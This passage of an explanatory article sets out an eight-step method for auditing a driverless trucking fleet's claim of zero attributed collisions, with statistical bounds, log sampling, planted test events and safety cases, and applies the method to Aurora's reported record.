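The auditor can get around this by using events that even a clean fleet has, such as near misses, scrapes or stops on the shoulder. Suppose highway cameras recorded 30 shoulder stops by the fleet's trucks, and the operator's log contains 24 of them. The log then records about 80% of such stops, and at least 64% at 95% confidence. Applying that figure to collisions assumes they are at least as easy to record as shoulder stops, which is plausible for a hard impact but less so for a light scrape.

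### 4. Sample the raw logs

A random sample can show whether the logs are sound. For each trip in the sample, the auditor checks that the sensor data exist, that the software version is right, and that the summary agrees with the data. If 5% of the logs had an error, 59 randomly chosen ones would all be clean with a probability of only

0.95^59 = 4.8%

So 59 clean logs show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% are bad. Getting that down to 1% takes 299 clean logs.

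Random sampling is very unlikely to find rare dangerous events. At 60 miles per hour, 440,000 miles take 440,000 minutes. If three of those minutes contain a dangerous moment, a random sample of 299 one-minute clips has a 0.2% chance of including any of them. Showing that fewer than one clip in a million is dangerous would take about three million clean clips, far more than the fleet has recorded.

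The auditor should therefore review the clips most likely to show trouble, such as those involving hard braking, interventions by people on board, requests for remote help, or complaints from other drivers. Suppose there are 2,000 such clips, and they include two of the three dangerous moments. One person can watch them all in about 33 hours and will probably notice both.

Targeted review is good at finding failures, but it is weak evidence that none remain. A random sample from the other 438,000 clips is still worth reviewing to check the triggers. But even if a sample of 299 is entirely clean, up to 1% of the rest, or about 4,400 clips, could be bad.

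### 5. Plant test events

The auditor can measure detection sensitivity directly by planting test events in the recording system. For example, engineers could stage a light scrape on a test track and feed the sensor data into the system as if they came from a truck in service. Someone could also phone the fleet's emergency number to report that a truck had clipped a mirror. The staff who handle these events should not know which are tests, and the auditor follows each test to see whether it reaches the operator's final list.

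If all 59 planted events appear on the list, the sensitivity is at least 95%, by the same arithmetic as for the logs. If one is missing, the auditor needs 93 planted events in total to support the same figure.

The planted events have to resemble the failures that matter, because a system that catches 59 hard impacts may still miss most light scrapes. A few senior people also have to know about the test, so that nobody sends a false crash report to the regulator.

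### 6. Judge attribution again

An operator that attributes every collision to someone else can be right each time, but the auditor needs other people to check. These reviewers should get the video, sensor data and road layout, but not the operator's verdict. The auditor should also mix in collisions from other fleets, including some that the automated vehicle clearly caused. Otherwise the reviewers may guess that the expected answer is always "not attributed".

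For each collision, auditors should say separately who was legally at fault, whether a competent human driver would have avoided it, and whether the software contributed. These answers can differ. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) describes how NHTSA analysts classified 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles. In 94% of sideswipes between light vehicles traveling in the same direction, the other vehicle struck the automated one. But in one crash, a car had stopped at the curb of a one-lane street to let a passenger out, and the passenger opened the door into a passing SUV. The software had chosen where to stop, although it didn't drive the car into the SUV.

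If the operator recorded 12 collisions and the reviewers agree that the system caused none of them, probably no more than 22% of such verdicts are wrong. If the reviewers reverse one verdict, the record has one failure, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7. The upper bound on the fleet's failure rate then rises from 6.8 to 10.8 per million miles. If they reverse two, it rises to 14.3.

### 7. Discount old versions and easier conditions

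Miles from an earlier version count only if an analysis shows that the changes since then don't matter for the claim. Pan and colleagues apply this strictly to AI systems. They say the operator should document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects.

Conditions need a different adjustment, because the record may include every condition but in different proportions from the planned driving. Suppose 2% of the 440,000 miles were driven in heavy rain, and the operator now plans to drive 10% of its miles in heavy rain.

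| Condition | Miles in the record | Share of future miles | Future miles that would include as much of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 8,800 | 10% | 88,000 |
| Everything else | 431,200 | 90% | 479,000 |

The smallest number in the last column is the effective exposure, here 88,000 miles. To see why, let the collision rates in the two conditions be λ₁ and λ₂. A clean record has the probability

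e^(−(8,800 λ₁ + 431,200 λ₂))

For this to be at least 5%, the sum in the inner brackets can't exceed about 3. Within that limit, the future collision rate, 0.1 λ₁ + 0.9 λ₂, is highest if all of the risk is in heavy rain. The worst case is then 3/88,000 collisions per mile, or about 34 per million miles.

This is harsh because it assumes good driving in dry weather is no evidence of good driving in rain. An operator that disagrees can present evidence that the two are related. If the record contains no miles in a planned condition, the effective exposure is zero and there is no bound.

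### 8. Recompute the bound and state the claim

If the record shows no failures, the corrected upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(d·n), where n is the effective exposure and d is the detection sensitivity. For 88,000 effective miles and a sensitivity of 95%, the bound is 36 collisions per million miles, about five times the bound calculated from the raw mileage.

If the auditor is 95% confident in the sensitivity and 95% confident in the bound, the combined result is guaranteed only 90% confidence. To get 95% overall, the auditor needs 97.5% confidence in each. For the sensitivity, that means detecting 72 of 72 planted events instead of 59 of 59. For the bound, the 3 used to calculate it becomes 3.7, which raises the bound to 44.

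To be useful to customers, the published result should include the conditions rather than just call the record "perfect". For example, it could read, "At 95% confidence, trucks with this software have fewer than 44 attributed collisions per million miles on these routes, if at most a tenth of the miles are in heavy rain."

### Applying the steps to Aurora

Aurora claims zero collisions attributed to the Aurora Driver in nearly 440,000 driverless miles through June 2026. An outsider can complete most of step 1 but can't tell how "attributed" is defined or who applies the definition. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) reports that observers sat in the driver's seat, so "driverless" needs a definition too.

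The mileage is believable. Aurora passed 250,000 miles in January 2026 and 370,000 in April, or about 7,000 to 14,000 miles a week. The trucks it runs for Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week each, so two to four trucks could have covered that distance. Land Line, a truckers' magazine, reported that Aurora had five driverless trucks in regular service after the third quarter of 2025.

Aurora's revenue also fits its reported mileage. Its supervised and driverless trucks together drove about 800,000 commercial miles from February through April, and the company took in $1 million from January through March, or very roughly a dollar a mile. That is a plausible price for hauling freight, but it doesn't show how many of the miles were driverless. All of these figures come from Aurora, so they show only that its numbers are consistent with each other.

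For step 3, the best public source is the crash files on NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, which anyone can download and filter by company. Each Aurora report from a driverless trip would describe a collision that Aurora either attributed to something else or should have counted. One file covers June 16, 2025, through May 15, 2026, so an outsider also needs the archive for the first weeks of Aurora's record and a later file for the last six weeks.

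These files have two weaknesses for an audit. First, companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the vehicle was within its approved operating conditions, and the description of the crash, all of which an auditor needs for steps 6 and 7. Second, since June 2025, companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no reportable crash. A missing report could therefore mean that there was no crash, that the damage was too small to report, or that the company didn't know about the crash.

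Police records may not supply the missing information. After two crashes involving Waymo's test trucks in 2022, TechCrunch wrote that Texas's official crash reports appeared insufficient to fully record such incidents, and that the crashes might never have become public without the federal order.

The claim certainly excludes some collisions with Aurora trucks. Aurora's *Stories from the road* describes how a vehicle sideswiped one of its trucks between Fort Worth and El Paso. The Aurora Driver detected the impact within milliseconds, and the operator on board took over and stopped. This collision wouldn't count against the perfect record because another driver caused it and the trip was supervised. The case is also very weak evidence that the system reliably detects collisions, because one detection in one collision supports a sensitivity of only 5%, and a collision that nobody noticed could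 never have become a case study.

Steps 4 to 6 require Aurora's cooperation, but the company already collects most of what an auditor would need. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the trucks log sensor data and the state of the driving system, and the company keeps version records for its software and driving logs. It flags every operator intervention and may replay it in simulation to see what the truck would have done without it. It also tracks changes in the rate of hard braking, but the section on that indicator gives no figures.

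Step 7 removes the most, because none of the 440,000 miles come from the trucks Aurora launched in July 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the company outfitting them aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

Suppose Aurora opened its logs and everything went well: the mileage was right, the system caught 59 of 59 planted events, and the reviewers confirmed every verdict. As a rough way of leaving out the oldest software, count only the miles since the total passed 250,000. That leaves about 190,000 miles and a bound of

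3 / (0.95 × 190,000) = 16.6 collisions per million miles

or one in about 60,000 miles. This applies to the older trucks in the mix of weather they drove in. For the new ones, an auditor would need either new miles or good evidence that they are no worse.

| Step | Can an outsider do it for Aurora? |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | Mostly, except for the rule on attribution and who applies it |
| 2. Rebuild exposure | Only as a check for consistency |
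| 3. Compare with independent records | Partly, with federal reports and any police records or lawsuits |
| 4. Sample the logs | No |
| 5. Plant test events | No, apart from reports by phone |
| 6. Judge attribution again | Only for crashes with a full public description |
| 7. Discount old exposure | Roughly, using announcements of new hardware and software |
| 8. Recompute the bound | Yes, but only on the assumption that Aurora's figures are right |

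An outsider should get the company's agreement even before phoning in the false reports in step 5, because the calls would waste the time of people who handle real emergencies.

### Where the result fits in a safety case

Even a fully audited bound covers only one kind of failure. A safety case is the usual place to combine it with other evidence. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment, and it breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each.

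UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and asks companies to attach measurable indicators to the case's claims, so that operating data can contradict them. Assurance 2.0, a method proposed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, puts more emphasis on doubt by requiring the people writing the argument to look for "defeaters", or reasons it could be wrong, and deal with each one.

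In a safety case for the fleet in the example, the bound of 44 per million would support a claim about the collision rate. Four other claims would support the bound: that the mileage is right, that the system records at least 95% of collisions, that independent reviewers agree with the attributions, and that the miles resemble future operation. If new trucks have different brakes, that would be a defeater, or a reason to doubt, the last claim. Until somebody answers that objection, the bound should not count as evidence about the new trucks, even if the record is clean.

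Aurora uses safety cases too, with separate ones for trucks with and without an operator. The company also recognizes that driving on real roads isn't enough, since the most dangerous situations are also the rarest. For instance, it had never seen a person lying in the lane on a public road, so it staged this on a test track.

Engineers also simulated fatal collisions involving heavy trucks that happened on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. According to the report, the Aurora Driver would have prevented all 29 collisions started by a truck it could have been driving. Even if the simulator were perfect, 29 out of 29 would show only that the system would prevent at least 90% of such crashes. An auditor would want to repeat the test with crashes the engineers had never seen.

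The most useful document to ask for may be a list of accepted risks. When the Aurora Driver fails to meet a safety requirement in testing, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk, or have its Safety Review Board, made up of the company's own senior leaders, accept it. The board's decisions may all be reasonable, but a later failure would be less surprising where it accepted a risk, so an auditor could concentrate the log review there.

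### Access and independence

An auditor can complete all eight steps only with certain rights:

- to read the raw logs and the version history
- to choose the samples and plant events without warning the staff involved
- to talk to employees, customers and insurers
- to publish the result without the operator's approval
- to be paid the same whatever the result

Airlines already give observers some of this access by letting them sit in the cockpit on normal flights. No arrangement described here gives observers nearly as much access to automated vehicles in the United States.

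NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes, but it doesn't let outsiders inspect their logs. It still matters because, according to IIHS (2026), it is the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. It also depends on renewal, and in May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to reinstate the data collection for three years.

Safety reports like Aurora's are voluntary. The truckers' association OOIDA complained that "mostly voluntary" federal reporting leaves truckers and the public uninformed, according to Land Line. That complaint is fair for near misses, mileage and interventions, but too broad for crashes, which companies must report. Amy Witherite, the founder of a Texas law firm, similarly complained that she wanted more specific details in Aurora's safety report, Government Technology reported.

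Companies can also commission an audit themselves. In June 2024, Aurora hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to examine its safety management system, which is how the company makes decisions about risk. Over two months, the auditors read documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety managers and a random selection of employees. They concluded that the system was effective. This is evidence about the organization, but the audit took place before Aurora had any driverless commercial miles, so it can't confirm the record. When a company advertises both a perfect record and an independent audit, readers could easily assume that the auditors checked the record.

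Some developers of general AI systems let outside organizations such as METR evaluate their models. To test a claim like "our agents have caused no serious incident," these evaluators would need the rights listed above, especially the right to choose their own samples.

### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

The work in an audit depends mainly on the number of suspicious events and only slightly on the number of miles. Having three people watch the 2,000 clips in the example would take 100 hours in total. Even a 1,000-hour audit at $300 an hour would cost $300,000, about 0.2% of the $159 million in operating cash that Aurora used in the first quarter of 2026. The burden would be heavier for a small company, which could do steps 1 and 8 itself, publish the bound with its assumptions, and stop calling the record perfect.

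Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold records from the public than from an auditor. None of the eight steps requires the source code, and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals, such as miles by version and the number of reversed verdicts. Companies may reasonably worry more about lawsuits, since a list of near misses would help anyone suing them. Aviation partly solved this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes, but automated vehicles would need similar rules.

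Gaming is the hardest of the three problems. Once an auditor selects clips by hard braking, engineers can make the trucks brake just below the threshold without making them any safer. Staff may learn to recognize planted events. A company can also avoid finding out about failures. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) urges NHTSA to ensure that no serious incident goes unreported just because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicle data.

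Several precautions make it harder for an operator to hide failures. The auditor can keep some of the triggers secret and change them between audits. The operator can deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a third party, which makes any later change detectable. The auditor can also treat a missing log as a failure until the operator explains it, so the operator gains nothing by not keeping records. A company could still falsify its data before depositing the fingerprint, but that would require deliberate fraud by people who might later reveal it.

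The definitions are also much easier to agree on before anyone knows which events they will exclude. There is little time to agree on them for Aurora's new trucks, since a fleet of 200 would pass the old total within days.
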